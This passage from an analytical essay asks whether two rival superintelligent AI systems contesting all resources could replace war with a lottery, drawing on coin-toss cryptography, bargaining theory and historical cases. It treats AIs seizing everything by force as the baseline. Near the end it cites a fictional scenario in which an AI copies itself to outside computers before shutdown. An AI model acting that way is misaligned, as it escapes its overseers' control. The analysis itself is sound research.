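This would prevent waste only if neither side could change its odds afterwards. If the odds depend on how many weapons each side could build, A can improve its odds by building factories, and the race shifts from weapons to factories. A and B could avoid this by basing the odds on each side's potential at some past date. But they would still have to agree on what that potential was, and potential is at least as easy to exaggerate as existing forces. They would also have to stop arming while they talked,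 because if the talks failed, only actual weapons would count. Otherwise, a side that was catching up would have a reason to prolong the talks.

The reply also assumes that the two sides are in contact. An AI system that expects to meet a rival someday has nobody to make an agreement with yet, and it may arm itself to be ready for either war or negotiation. By the time the two meet, both may have wasted a great deal. The arms-race objection therefore means that a lottery agreed late would save much less than one agreed early, though it does not show that war would be better than a lottery.

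### Tossing a coin at a distance

Once A and B have agreed on the odds, they need a random event that neither controls. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) shows how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin by exchanging messages. Blum's example is a divorced couple in different cities who want to decide who gets the car. If one of them tossed a real coin and reported the result over the phone, the other would have no reason to believe it.

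Blum's solution uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. In its simplest form, the toss has three steps:

1. A picks a secret whole number, puts it through the function and sends B the output.
2. B guesses whether the secret number is even or odd.
3. A reveals the number. B puts it through the function to check that the output matches, and wins if the guess was right.

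The first message commits A to its number, because a different number revealed after B's guess would not match the output. B cannot work out the number from the output, so B can only guess. If B guesses at random, B wins half the time whatever A picks, and if A picks at random, B cannot win more than half the time.

This version requires a function whose output gives no hint about whether the number is even or odd, and Blum was not sure that one existed. His full protocol avoids the problem by using squares. B multiplies two large primes, keeps them secret and sends A the product, *n*. A picks a number *x*, squares it, divides by *n* and sends B the remainder. Several numbers leave the same remainder when squared and divided by *n*. Half of them have a label of +1 and half a label of −1, and anyone can quickly calculate a given number's label. B guesses the label of A's number, and then A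 reveals *x*.

With *n* = 21, for example, the squares of 2, 5, 16 and 19 all leave a remainder of 4. The labels of 2 and 19 are −1, and those of 5 and 16 are +1. If A picked 2, B sees only the 4 and cannot tell whether the label is −1 or +1. A could cheat by claiming it had picked 5 if it knew that 5 gives the same remainder, but it could then also factor *n*, since 5 − 2 is 3 and 5 + 2 is 7. A therefore cannot find a second number with the opposite label unless it can factor *n*, which is easy for 21 but was far beyond the computers of 1981 for the 160-digit numbers that Blum proposed.

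B could also try to cheat by choosing an *n* for which all the numbers that leave the same remainder have the same label. B could then work out the label from the remainder. To guard against this, A first makes B answer 80 random challenges. With a bad *n*, B would have only a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of passing them all.

Uneven odds need only a small change. A commits to a number from 0 to 99, B openly names a number in the same range, and A reveals its own. They add the two numbers and keep the last two digits. If either side chose at random, every result from 00 to 99 is equally likely, so they can give A a 60 percent chance by agreeing that A wins on anything below 60. Tosses among more than two parties are harder because some parties can collude. IACR (2024), an association of cryptographers, announced research that gives a protocol for tossing a coin with any odds, in which dishonest parties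 can't gain by cheating even if they are the majority.

All these methods rely on problems that the parties cannot solve. Blum assumed that a thousand of the fastest computers of his day could not factor *n* within five years. A superintelligence might secretly discover a quick way to factor numbers, or to reverse whichever function the two sides had chosen. It could then pick the winner while appearing to follow the rules. Moran, Naor and Segev report in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that earlier work proved that even a toss as weak as Blum's requires one-way functions, so a cleverer exchange of messages cannot remove this dependence. If A and B fear that the other can solve these problems, they may prefer a physical process that both can inspect.

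### Quitting a lost toss

A more basic weakness is that A learns the result before B does. Once B has guessed, A knows who has won and can stop replying if it has lost. How much A gains from this depends on what B does next.

If B insisted on starting again, A could quit every losing toss until it won one. If B instead tosses its own coin and accepts the result, A wins half the time on the first toss and half of the remaining times on the second, which is 75 percent in total. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021) gives the same result for Blum's protocol, expressed as a bias (departure from the correct odds) of 1/4.

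Longer protocols reduce this bias but cannot eliminate it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that in any two-party toss with *r* rounds of messages, at least one side can shift the other's result by quitting at the right moment. If the two sides always agree on the result when both are honest, that side can shift it by at least 1/(8*r* + 2), which is about 1.2 percentage points with 10 rounds and 0.12 with 100.

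Cleve considers the result each side would fall back on if the other quit at each point in the protocol. Before the two sides exchange any messages, their fallback results are independent, so they match no more often than chance allows. At the end they always match. The messages must therefore create the match, and at some point along the way one side's fallback has changed while the other's has not yet changed to match. A cheat can follow the protocol, watch its own fallback and quit when it likes the result the other side is left with. Cleve lists 4*r* + 1 simple strategies of this kind and shows that their average bias is at least the stated amount, so at least one of them achieves it.

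The obvious way to use more rounds is to toss many coins and go by the majority. A side that quits can then spoil only one coin, which matters only when the count is nearly tied, and the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√*r*. Moran and colleagues found a protocol with much less bias. It picks a secret round at random, sends each side meaningless random results before that round, and sends both the real result from then on. If one side quits, the other keeps the last result it received. Quitting helps only in the round where the real result first appears, and the quitter doesn't know which round that is. For long protocols, the remaining bias is about twice Cleve's minimum.

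A bias this small hardly matters to A and B. A fair lottery is worth 0.18 more than war to each of them, and the bias left in a hundred-round toss would reduce the cheated side's gain by only about 0.0025, or 1.4 percent. But Cleve and the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo later proved that a side with unlimited computing power can always shift the result by an amount proportional to 1/√*r*, merely by choosing when to quit. Keeping the bias near a tenth of a percentage point could then take on the order of a million rounds. Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Game Theory Does Not Always Help* that without computational assumptions, a toss that nobody can bias requires an honest majority, which is impossible when one of two parties cheats.

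### Making the quitter pay

A simpler answer is to count anyone who quits as the loser. A then gains nothing by falling silent when it would have lost, and if it quits when it is winning, B wins instead. *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) calls this weak fairness, which means a cheat can bias the result, but not in its own favour. *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretic Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Wu, Asharov and Shi, 2022) points out that honest play in Blum's protocol is therefore a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can do better by cheating if the other is honest. Cleve's limit applies to a stronger standard, under which a cheat cannot bias the result in either direction.

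Weak fairness is enough for two rivals for the same prize, but they must be able to tell who quit. A could claim that B's guess never arrived, or B could block A's last message and declare A the loser. Blum foresaw such disputes and had both sides sign their messages, so a judge could work out what happened and force them to finish the toss. Chung and colleagues replace the judge's records with a public message board, such as a blockchain, where everyone can see whether a message appeared on time. Two superintelligences would need a board that neither could tamper with.

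Deposits discourage quitting even when there is no judge. In *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (2013), Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues designed commitments with a deadline. Party A locks up a deposit when it commits to its number. It can get the deposit back only by revealing the number, and if it misses the deadline, party B can take the deposit. In *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, Bentov and Kumaresan extend the idea to lotteries and other joint calculations, where a party that sees the output and then quits pays a penalty agreed in advance.

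The deposit has to be worth more than whatever the quitter could gain, so it may be enormous when two convex agents are contesting everything. Suppose A and B each set aside a deposit from their half of the resources and toss for the rest, which is the stake. If A quits, B keeps both deposits and tosses its own coin for the stake. A losing agent can then either finish the toss and recover its deposit, or quit and give up the deposit for an even chance of winning the stake. With the squared utility curve, it will finish only if its deposit is at least 29.3 percent of all the resources.

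Deposits of that size leave only about 41 percent to toss for. The winner gets 70.7 percent and the loser 29.3 percent, which makes the lottery worth 0.293 to each side, less than the 0.32 they expect from war. The loser's guaranteed refund is in effect a small fixed share, which these agents don't value much. They would do better with the rule that a quitter loses, because quitting then brings no second toss and even a small deposit is enough to deter it.

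Someone also has to hold the deposits. In the Bitcoin schemes, a large network of computers holds them, and the gamblers cannot overrule it. A and B might together control every computer that matters, so they would need some other holder that neither could overpower. Finding one would be much harder if they wanted to put the whole stake in escrow.

Quitting a toss partway through is a small version of reneging on its result. In both cases, an agent accepts a gamble because it is better than the alternative, learns that it has lost, and stops cooperating to get another chance. An agent that quits during the toss wants a second toss, which A and B can rule out by agreeing beforehand that whoever quits loses. After the toss, the loser's other chance is war. If A loses, B can prove it with a signed record of every message, but A still has half the resources and all its weapons.

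## Why the loser has reason to fight after the draw

### What A does when it loses

Suppose B wins the coin toss and nobody disputes the result. A can either hand over its half of the resources or fight. Handing them over leaves A with nothing, which is worth 0 to it. The toss has not changed either side's weapons, so A still has an even chance of winning a war and taking whatever resources are left. That chance is worth 0.32 to A, so A fights.

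A may have been sincere when it agreed to the toss. But the lottery was worth 0.5 before the draw because that was the average of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and A now knows that it got 0.

B can predict this, and A can predict the same about B. If each expects the other to fight after losing, both expect a war whichever way the coin lands. The lottery is then worth 0.32 to each, the same as the war it was meant to replace. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has also raised the worry that the loser of a coin toss would renege.

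### Why a different draw would not help

No lottery, whatever its odds or number of prizes, will be self-enforcing while A and B both stay as strong as they were before the draw.

However the draw is designed, each outcome gives A some share *x* and B the rest. Once the draw is over, that outcome is a fixed split. A accepts it only if *x* is worth at least A's war value, and B only if 1 − *x* is worth at least B's. If neither side's strength has changed, these war values are the same as before the draw, so any outcome both accept is a fixed split they would also have accepted before it. For A and B no such split exists, so every outcome leaves at least one of them preferring to fight.

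The proof applies to any two agents that reject every fixed split in favour of war, which are the agents the lottery was proposed for. It does not depend on the squared curve or on even odds.

Agents that would accept a fixed split rather than fight can hold a lottery that enforces itself, but only if the gap between the prizes is small. If war destroyed 40 percent of the resources, for instance, A and B could toss a coin for shares of 57.6 and 42.4 percent. The loser would have no reason to fight, because 42.4 percent is the least that either would accept. But the toss is worth only 0.256 to each, barely more than the 0.25 from an equal split.

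A toss for everything would fail in a different way if war were that destructive. A could lose the toss and keep its half anyway. B would rather accept an equal split than fight, so it would leave A alone, and the toss would have no effect. When war destroys only 20 percent, B would rather fight than accept half, so A's refusal to give up its half leads to war even if A never attacks.

Risk-averse agents can avoid this problem by dividing the resources. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of economic models, considers two sides with concave utility that know each other's strength and gain nothing by striking first. If they divide the resources in proportion to strength, each prefers its share to war, so the division holds without a treaty. The survey mentions a coin toss only in a footnote, which adds that pride or ideology can rule one out.

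The proof still holds if the loser, A, must hand over its factories and weapons along with everything else. A would be too weak to fight afterwards, but it decides whether to comply while it still has them. Handing them over in stages does not help, because A can foresee the full loss, and its chance of winning a war is highest before the first stage.

Baliga and Sjöström call a similar problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone. If wealth is power, each payment makes the recipient more dangerous. They note that a series of short-term deals can sometimes keep the peace, provided power changes smoothly with wealth and the recipient can at least keep short promises. Such deals work when the payer expects to have something left at the end, but the loser of a toss for everything expects to be left with nothing.

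### Leaving the loser a share

The winner could let the loser keep a consolation share *s*, which is worth *s*² to the loser under the squared curve. If the loser still has a chance *q* of winning a war, fighting is worth 0.64*q*, so the loser accepts the result only if *s*² is at least 0.64*q*.

If the loser is as strong as it was before the draw, *q* is 0.5 and *s* would have to be 56.6 percent, which is more than the winner would get. A smaller share can work only if the loser has become weaker since the draw. The share must also be small enough that the lottery is still worth holding. Before the draw, each side has an even chance of getting 1 − *s* or *s*, so the lottery is worth 0.5(1 − *s*)² + 0.5*s*². This falls to 0.32, the value of war, when *s* reaches about 23.5 percent.

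| Share the loser keeps | Value of the lottery to each side before the toss | Highest chance of winning a war at which the loser stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.41 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.34 | 6.3% |
| 23.5% | 0.32 | 8.7% |

Even with the most generous share, therefore, the loser's chance of winning a war must fall from 50 percent to about 8.7 percent before it would accept the result. Small shares have almost no effect, because the loser values a tenth of the resources at only a hundredth of the whole. A 20 percent share would stop an agent with the square-root curve from fighting even at full strength, but such agents have no use for the lottery.

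A consolation share also works only if the winner has no reason to take it by force. Powell makes the general point in a model where two sides divide a stream of resources over many periods. A side that is about to become stronger can credibly promise only what it could not get for itself by fighting. Suppose B has won, A has kept 23.5 percent and A's chance of winning a war has fallen to 8.7 percent. Peace and a war to take A's share are then each worth 0.585 to B, so B would attack if A were any weaker.

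If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, B gains nothing by fighting A for a share of 20 percent or less. But a war against an almost helpless rival would probably do less damage. If it destroyed only 5 percent of the resources and B were certain to win, B would fight for any share above 5 percent. For a small share to be safe, A would have to be too weak to contest the result but still strong enough that a war would destroy at least as much as B could take.

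### Why a war can settle what a toss cannot

The loser of a war also ends up with nothing, but in the example it does not fight again. The war has destroyed or disarmed it, so it has no chance of winning another.

Political scientists disagree about how well this describes real wars. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) argue in *The Armed Peace* that an explanation of a war caused by a commitment problem must also show how fighting removes the problem. Eliminating one side would remove it, but by their count 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. In most cases, both sides could have kept fighting but chose to stop.

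The paper's model treats war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. Each battle depletes both sides' resources and may cause one side to collapse. Early in the war, neither side can deter a surprise attack, because both want peace too much to threaten a long fight believably. Destruction gradually changes this by reducing what either could gain by continuing to fight. The sides may settle only when they are close to exhaustion, after losing more than the prize was worth.

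For A and B, such a truce would be a fixed split of whatever the war had left. If they were still evenly matched, the truce would hold only if further fighting threatened to destroy at least 29.3 percent of the remainder. Exhaustion might bring them to that point, but a war that ended this way would be worth less to them than the clean gamble in the example. That would give them more reason to avoid war, but it wouldn't make the result of a toss any easier to enforce.

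A war that ends in victory wastes resources, but it also takes away the loser's ability to fight. A lottery avoids the waste but leaves the loser still able to do so.

The toss may even give the winner a reason to attack first. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, when one side attacks and the other stands idle, only the idle side risks collapsing in that battle. Suppose surprise would also raise the attacker's chance of winning the whole war from 50 to 60 percent. Attacking first is then worth 0.384, and being attacked first is worth 0.256. If B wins the toss, it can strike immediately or wait to see whether A hands over its half. Waiting is better only if B thinks A is at least 17 percent likely to comply. If B thinks compliance is less likely than that, it will attack before A can hand anything over, even if A meant to honour the result.

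Powell's comparison with arbitration shows that the lottery lacks a way to bind the loser. Suppose two firms dispute a contract worth $100. Each has an even chance of winning in court, and a trial would cost each of them $20. If an arbitrator's ruling is not binding, the firm that loses gets $0 by accepting it but can expect $30 from a trial, so it sues, and both firms still pay the trial costs that arbitration was meant to save.

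Firms can solve this by agreeing to binding arbitration, because a court will then refuse to rehear the case and will order the loser to pay. A and B have no authority above them that could do either. Their alternative to the lottery is war, as the firms' alternative to arbitration is court, and the loser can still go to war after the toss.

### People who accept a losing toss

People do not always behave as this reasoning predicts. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), 198 students played a game in pairs for a prize of 100 francs, worth one dollar. A fair coin flip first decided which player would get the prize. If both accepted the result, that player took the prize and the round ended. If either refused, they fought for it by spending money, and each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending.

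This is the contest model from the arms-race calculation, with a prize of 100 francs. In theory, each player spends 25 francs on the fight and expects a profit of 25. The loser of the toss gets nothing by accepting the result, so he should always refuse and fight. Losers actually accepted 58 percent of the time when the experimenters imposed the toss. When the players could choose whether to have one, losers accepted 61 percent of the time if the toss was free and 78 percent if each player had paid 5 francs for it.

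Charging for the toss did not reduce fighting overall. Both players agreed to pay in only 26 percent of rounds, so pairs avoided a fight in 20 percent, compared with 54 percent when the toss was compulsory. Kimbrough and colleagues think the fee worked mainly as a signal that players willing to pay it meant to abide by the toss.

The signal would be much less reliable in a single toss. A cheat who plans to refuse any loss might meet a partner who will accept one. The cheat then gets 100 francs half the time and expects 25 from a fight the other half, which averages 57.5 after the fee. An honest player expects 45, so the cheat has more reason to pay the fee. In the experiment, a cheat might have hesitated because each pair stayed together for 30 rounds, and a partner who had been cheated once could refuse to toss again.

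The players may also have cared about fairness or disliked fighting, and giving up a dollar is a weak test of whether a loser will accept the result. The experiment shows that people can settle some disputes by coin toss without an enforcer, but it is poor evidence about two agents that toss once for everything and care only about their share.

A related experiment, *Parity Promotes Peace*, let both sides agree before the conflict began to decide the outcome by a fair coin flip. Theory predicts that risk-neutral players of similar strength will accept the coin flip, and that a much stronger player will prefer to fight. The option prevented some but not all conflicts between similar players, and it also reduced conflict between players of very different strength.

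### Repeated draws

If A and B expect to toss many times, the loser of one toss risks its chance of winning later ones by fighting. How much this discourages fighting depends on how the agents value gains that arrive at different times.

Suppose a stock of resources of the same size arrives every period, such as the energy a star gives off in a year. Each agent values a share *x* of one period's stock at *x*². Its total utility is the sum over all periods, discounted by a factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, for each period it has to wait. A and B toss for the whole stock every period. If the loser ever refuses the result, they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on, less the damage, as in Powell's model of a stream of resources.

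A loser that accepts the result gets 0 in the current period and an average of 0.5 in each later one, which is worth 0.5*δ*/(1 − *δ*) in total, where *δ* is the discount factor. A loser that fights gets an average of 0.32 in every period, starting now, for a total of 0.32/(1 − *δ*). Accepting is at least as good as fighting if 0.5*δ* is at least 0.32, so *δ* has to be at least 0.64. If *δ* is 0.9, accepting is worth 4.5 and fighting 3.2. If *δ* is 0.5, accepting is worth 0.5 and fighting 0.64, so the loser fights.

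The threshold stays at 0.64 even if the sides are unequal, as long as the odds of the toss match their strength. A weaker side is less likely to win the toss, but it is also less likely to win a war, so the value of both options falls in the same proportion.

A threshold of 0.64 is easy to meet if the periods are short and both agents are patient. However, the discount factor also has to account for the chance that the arrangement will break down for some other reason. An agent that thinks its rival may soon invent a decisive weapon will put little value on future tosses. A known final toss would be worse, because its loser would have no later tosses to protect and would fight. The loser of the toss before that would expect a war in the next period anyway, so it would do better to fight immediately, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier toss. Kimbrough and colleagues' players knew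 that the thirtieth round was the last, and the researchers left that round out of their analysis because behaviour changed near the end.

The calculation also assumes that agents cannot turn their winnings into weapons. If they can, a side that wins several tosses may become strong enough to prefer war to another fair toss. It would do so once its chance of winning a war exceeded about 78 percent, since 0.78 × 0.64 is roughly 0.5. Resetting the odds after each toss to match the sides' new strength would satisfy the side that was ahead, but the side that was behind would then lose both the current stock and part of its chance of winning later ones. Even if it were almost perfectly patient, it would fight rather than accept a loss that cut its strength by more than 36 percent, for example from 50 percent to below 32. The results of tosses for small stakes are therefore easier to enforce than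 those for large ones, which is consistent with Powell's finding that large, rapid shifts in power lead to war.

### Dividing one prize into many draws

Many risk-seeking agents, such as one with a gigantic project to complete, would care about their total rather than their share in each period. Tossing a coin for each part of the stock in turn makes the gamble less attractive to such an agent.

If A and B divide the stock in half and toss for each half, A has a 25 percent chance of getting everything, a 50 percent chance of getting half and a 25 percent chance of getting nothing. With the squared curve this is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, compared with 0.5 for a single toss. With *n* equal parts and a separate toss for each, the value is 0.25 + 0.25/*n*. Three tosses are worth 0.333, slightly better than war, but four are worth 0.3125, slightly worse. With many tosses, each side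 will probably finish with close to half, which is the fixed split both rejected at the beginning.

Even splitting the stock across two or three tosses leaves the loser with reason to fight. If A loses the first of three tosses, it can get at most two-thirds of the stock, and the remaining tosses are worth about 0.167 to it. A war for the whole stock is still worth 0.32, so A would fight before the second toss.

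Repeating the lottery therefore helps with agents that like to gamble within each period but add up their gains over time. Agents that are risk-seeking about their total need a few draws with large stakes, and a loser has the most reason to reject those results.

### Contracts among Mafia families

The Mafia lotteries that Fearon mentions look more like the repeated tosses than a single toss for everything. His source is the sociologist Diego Gambetta's 1993 book *The Sicilian Mafia*. One construction contract would normally be a small part of a family's business, and a family that lost the draw could expect more contracts to come up. Fighting over one would have put all the later ones at risk.

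Members of such a scheme may also have had someone to enforce it. In *Conspiracy among the many*, Reuter and Gambetta (1996) argue that the Mafia's most important service to legitimate industries was to enforce, for a fee, agreements between independent firms to share out business. They draw on case studies from Sicily and the United States. They reject the common view that such protection was merely extortion, though they admit it was sometimes rapacious and unreliable.

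This evidence concerns agreements among firms that racketeers enforced. Fearon does not say why the families themselves would abide by a lottery. They may have wanted future contracts, feared retaliation, or expected other bosses to help punish a cheat. Two superintelligences drawing lots for everything would have no future contracts to lose, and there might be no third party strong enough to punish them.

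### The Battle of the Champions

An older story comes closer to a single contest for the whole prize. Herodotus's *Histories* (translated 1920) describes a dispute between Sparta and Argos over the district of Thyrea, which Sparta had taken from Argos. The two armies agreed that 300 men from each side would fight and the winning side would get the land. Everyone else went home, so that neither army could step in if it saw its champions losing.

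By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan, Othryades, were alive. The Argives assumed they had won and ran home. Othryades stripped the Argive dead of their armour, carried it to his camp and stayed at his post. When the armies returned the next day, both claimed victory, the Argives because more of their men had survived and the Spartans because the Argives had left the field. The argument turned into a full battle, which Sparta won after heavy losses on both sides.

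Like the small-scale war discussed earlier as a way of holding a draw, the agreement limited the force each side could use and kept most of both armies out of the fight. But it left those armies intact, so when the result was unwelcome, both cities could still fight the war they had meant to avoid. They lost nearly 600 champions as well as the men who died in the full battle that followed.

Neither side admitted that it had lost, so the case is not a clean example of reneging. In *The Battle of the Champions*, Brouwers quotes the historian Hans van Wees, who blames the failure on the lack of agreed rules for choosing a winner. A clear rule would have removed that excuse, but we can't know whether the losing city would then have given up the land. The argument about who had won may have been partly a pretext. Brouwers also warns that the contest may never have taken place. Herodotus uses the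 story to explain why Spartans wore their hair long and Argives cut theirs short.

The full battle did not end the dispute either. According to Herodotus, the Argives passed a law, backed by a curse, forbidding men to grow their hair long and women to wear gold until Argos recovered Thyrea. Thucydides reports in his *History of the Peloponnesian War* that more than a century later, Argive envoys negotiating a treaty with Sparta first asked for a city or private person to arbitrate over Thyrea. Sparta still held the land and would not let them discuss it.

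The envoys then persuaded Sparta to accept a clause in a proposed fifty-year treaty. Either city could challenge the other to settle the dispute over the land by battle, as they had once before, provided that neither was suffering from plague or war. According to the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the winners could not pursue the losers across the border, and the Spartans at first thought the idea "mere folly". The loser would have kept its surviving army and could have issued another challenge for the land without breaking the treaty.

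## Removing the means to fight before the result is known

The loser of the toss fights because it still has its weapons. A and B could instead give up their weapons earlier, while neither knows which of them will lose. They would settle their dispute in five steps:

1. Each side declares its resources and weapons.
2. Each side checks the other's declaration.
3. Both place everything in escrow, outside either side's control.
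4. They hold the draw.
5. The escrow holder releases everything to the winner.

### Why escrow has to come before the draw

If both sides give up their weapons before the draw, the loser can't fight the result, so the lottery is worth 0.5 to each side instead of 0.32. Each side gains 0.18 by giving up its ability to renege, provided the other does the same.

Once B has won the toss, only B gains from disarmament. If A gives up its weapons, B gains 0.68 because it gets the whole stock instead of an even chance in a destructive war, while A loses the 0.32 it could expect from fighting.

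Before the draw, each side also has a reason not to attack, because attacking would give up its chance in the lottery, which is worth 0.5. As with repeated tosses, a side gains by attacking only if its chance of winning a war is above about 78 percent. After the draw, the loser has nothing left to give up, so it gains by attacking if it has any chance of winning.

Making a large sacrifice to show good faith would not be an adequate substitute for removing the means to fight. A side that plans to fight if it loses values the draw more than an honest side does, so it would make the sacrifice too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a similar problem for the United States, which might want to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that an up-front sacrifice would convince anyone, because a state that planned to attack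 later would have even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm.

Pledging property that a cheater would forfeit works better in principle, but Patell and Guest warn that the gains from overwhelming power could be worth more than any pledge. A and B are also contesting everything, so they have nothing else to pledge. The remaining option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action taken now that makes a later attack difficult or impossible.

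### Powell's inefficiency condition

Powell uses his model of a stream of resources to give a general condition under which a coming shift in power leads to war. Suppose side 1 is about to become stronger and neither side can commit itself to future divisions. War follows if

*δM*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *S* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

Here *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are what sides 1 and 2 can secure by fighting in period *t*, *δ* is the discount factor, and *S* is the present value of all current and future resources. The left-hand side measures how far power shifts towards side 1. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, the value that a war would waste.

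The condition follows from the most that side 1 can credibly offer for peace. It can give up all of this period's stock, and it can promise whatever it could not take back by fighting next period. That promise is worth *δ*[*S* − *M*₁(*t* + 1)] today. If the stock and the promise together are worth less than *M*₂(*t*), side 2 does better to attack now. Rearranging this inequality gives the condition.

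Suppose two risk-neutral sides are evenly matched, each period's stock is worth 1 and *δ* is 0.9, so *S* is 10. War destroys 20 percent of the resources. Each side can then secure 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 by fighting, and the surplus from avoiding war is 2. A has lost a toss and must hand its weapons to B, after which B would be certain to win a war and could secure 8. The shift in power is 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, which is more than the surplus. B could credibly offer A at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 2.8, but A expects 4 from fighting, so A attacks before handing anything over.

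That offer is far more generous than the terms of the lottery, under which A gets nothing. Even a winner that wanted to compensate the loser could not promise enough to prevent war. With these numbers, B's chance of winning could rise from 50 to about 83 percent before war became unavoidable. For extremely patient sides, the limit is 75 percent.

An attack of this kind is a preventive war, in which a side fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Baliga and Sjöström describe the same problem in civil wars. A settlement often requires rebels to disband their army, which is itself a large shift in power. The rebels may reject even a very favourable offer from a weak government if they expect the government to break its word once it recovers.

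Putting the means to fight in escrow before the draw avoids the shift. If A and B disarm at the same pace, each keeps an even chance of winning a war until neither can fight one. In the example, the left side of the condition would be 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4, well below the surplus.

The condition must be applied carefully to risk-seeking sides, because it assumes that the resources have the same total value however the sides divide them. With the squared curve, an equal split of a single prize is worth only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in total. This makes it harder to offer the loser a share it would accept instead of fighting. If B were certain to win a later war that destroyed a fifth of the resources, it could credibly leave A up to 20 percent. That share is worth 0.2 to a risk-neutral A, half of the 0.4 it would expect from fighting now, but only 0.04 to a risk-seeking A, an eighth of the 0.32 it would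 expect. B could offer a second toss instead, but it would be the only armed side and could ignore a loss.

Before the draw, by contrast, being risk-seeking gives A and B a stronger reason to keep the peace. A risk-neutral side would break off the agreement and attack if its chance of winning rose above 62.5 percent, but A and B would need 78 percent, because damage to the prize reduces its value more for them.

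### Disarming without inviting an attack

The sides still have to put their weapons into escrow, and one may do so faster than the other. Suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the weapons still outside escrow. B then gains by attacking before the draw if it has more than about 3.6 times as many of those weapons as A.

If each side starts with ten units of weapons and they take turns giving up one, with A going first, the imbalance is small at first but grows each round. When A gives up its last unit, B still has one and is certain to win. If each side instead gives up half of its remaining weapons on each turn, the imbalance never exceeds two to one, so B's chance of winning is at most 67 percent. After ten rounds, each side has less than 0.1 percent of its original weapons.

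Halving may become unsafe as the sides disarm, because a war between nearly disarmed rivals would do less damage. If war would destroy only 5 percent of the stock, B would attack if its chance of winning were above about 55 percent. Each handover would then have to be less than a fifth of what a side had left. If war would destroy almost nothing, the sides would have to disarm almost perfectly in step.

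Some assets also can't be divided into small pieces. Powell's examples are a mountain pass or a river crossing, where one small concession can sharply change the military balance. In his model, such a jump makes war certain only if it is fairly large, at least 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the value. A and B might have comparable assets, such as the control codes for a whole missile defence, and would need to surrender them simultaneously.

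Most of these difficulties would disappear if the escrow holder could fight, using the weapons already in escrow to defend whichever side came under attack. Even if A had deposited all its weapons and B none, an attack by B would meet A's full arsenal, now used by the holder. B's chance of winning would still be 50 percent, so B would do better to wait for the draw. The pace of disarmament would no longer matter much, but A and B would have created a third power that ended up with all their weapons.

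### How large a hidden reserve would have to be

A might keep some of its forces out of the escrow without B noticing. Suppose B wins the draw and receives everything in escrow, and A then fights with its hidden reserve. If A's chance of winning equals its share of all the forces, a reserve of 2 percent of its original forces gives it a 1 percent chance. That chance is worth 0.0064 to A, while accepting the result is worth 0. When the loser gets nothing, a hidden reserve of any size makes reneging worthwhile.

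A consolation share changes this, and the escrow holder could protect that share from the winner. As before, A compares the value of its share with the value of fighting. The table gives the smallest reserve that would make fighting worthwhile, as a percentage of A's original forces. The last column assumes instead that each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its forces, so a large advantage counts for more.

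| Share the loser keeps | Reserve needed if chances follow forces | Reserve needed if chances follow forces squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any |
| 5% | 0.8% | 12% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 41% |

Whether putting only the stake in escrow would prevent a war depends on how forces translate into victories, which nobody knows for superintelligences. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's numerical examples, a side that controls none of the contested resources still has an even chance of winning. If strength came mostly from outside the stake, escrowing the stake alone would not prevent a war.

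B also has to consider how much A's cheating would harm it. If A has a reserve that gives it a 10 percent chance of winning the resulting war, and that war destroys a fifth of the stock, the draw is worth only 0.29 to B, so B would rather have fought at the beginning.

Inspections could deter A from hiding a reserve if they took place before the draw, when A still had something to lose. A hidden reserve that gives A a 10 percent chance of overturning a loss raises the value of the draw to A from 0.5 to 0.532. If A forfeited its whole deposit when the reserve was discovered, a chance of discovery just over 6 percent would be enough to deter it. If discovery only cancelled the agreement and led to the ordinary war, the chance would have to be about 15 percent. The sides should therefore keep inspecting after the deposits are in escrow, and finish before they hold the draw.

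The two sides can also discourage hiding forces by basing the odds on what each has declared and deposited. If A hides a tenth of its forces, its chance in the draw falls from 50 to 47.4 percent. Fighting with the reserve after a loss adds only about 0.017 to its expected payoff, which comes to 0.49 instead of 0.50. Declared forces improve A's chance of getting an undamaged prize, while hidden forces help only if A loses the draw, and then give it only a chance at a damaged prize. A small weapon is worth hiding only if secrecy makes it at least 56 percent more effective.

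Unfortunately, setting the lottery's odds by each side's strength also rewards the arms race described earlier. Fixing the odds in advance removes the reason to build more weapons, but each side still has a reason to hide the ones it already has.

Copies of the AI systems may be the hardest reserve to find. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario written with the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, a system called Agent-4 sends copies of itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional cloud providers around the world before it is shut down. Later, governments enforcing a treaty hope that undeclared computing power is below 5 percent of the total.

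If the loser of a draw controlled all of that 5 percent, and the chance of winning a war were proportional to computing power, the loser would have a 5 percent chance of winning. The winner would have to leave it about 18 percent of the stock to keep it from fighting. Before the draw, the lottery would then be worth about 0.35 to each side, only slightly more than war. A hidden copy might also wait and rebuild, so a reserve too small to matter on the day of the draw could become dangerous later.

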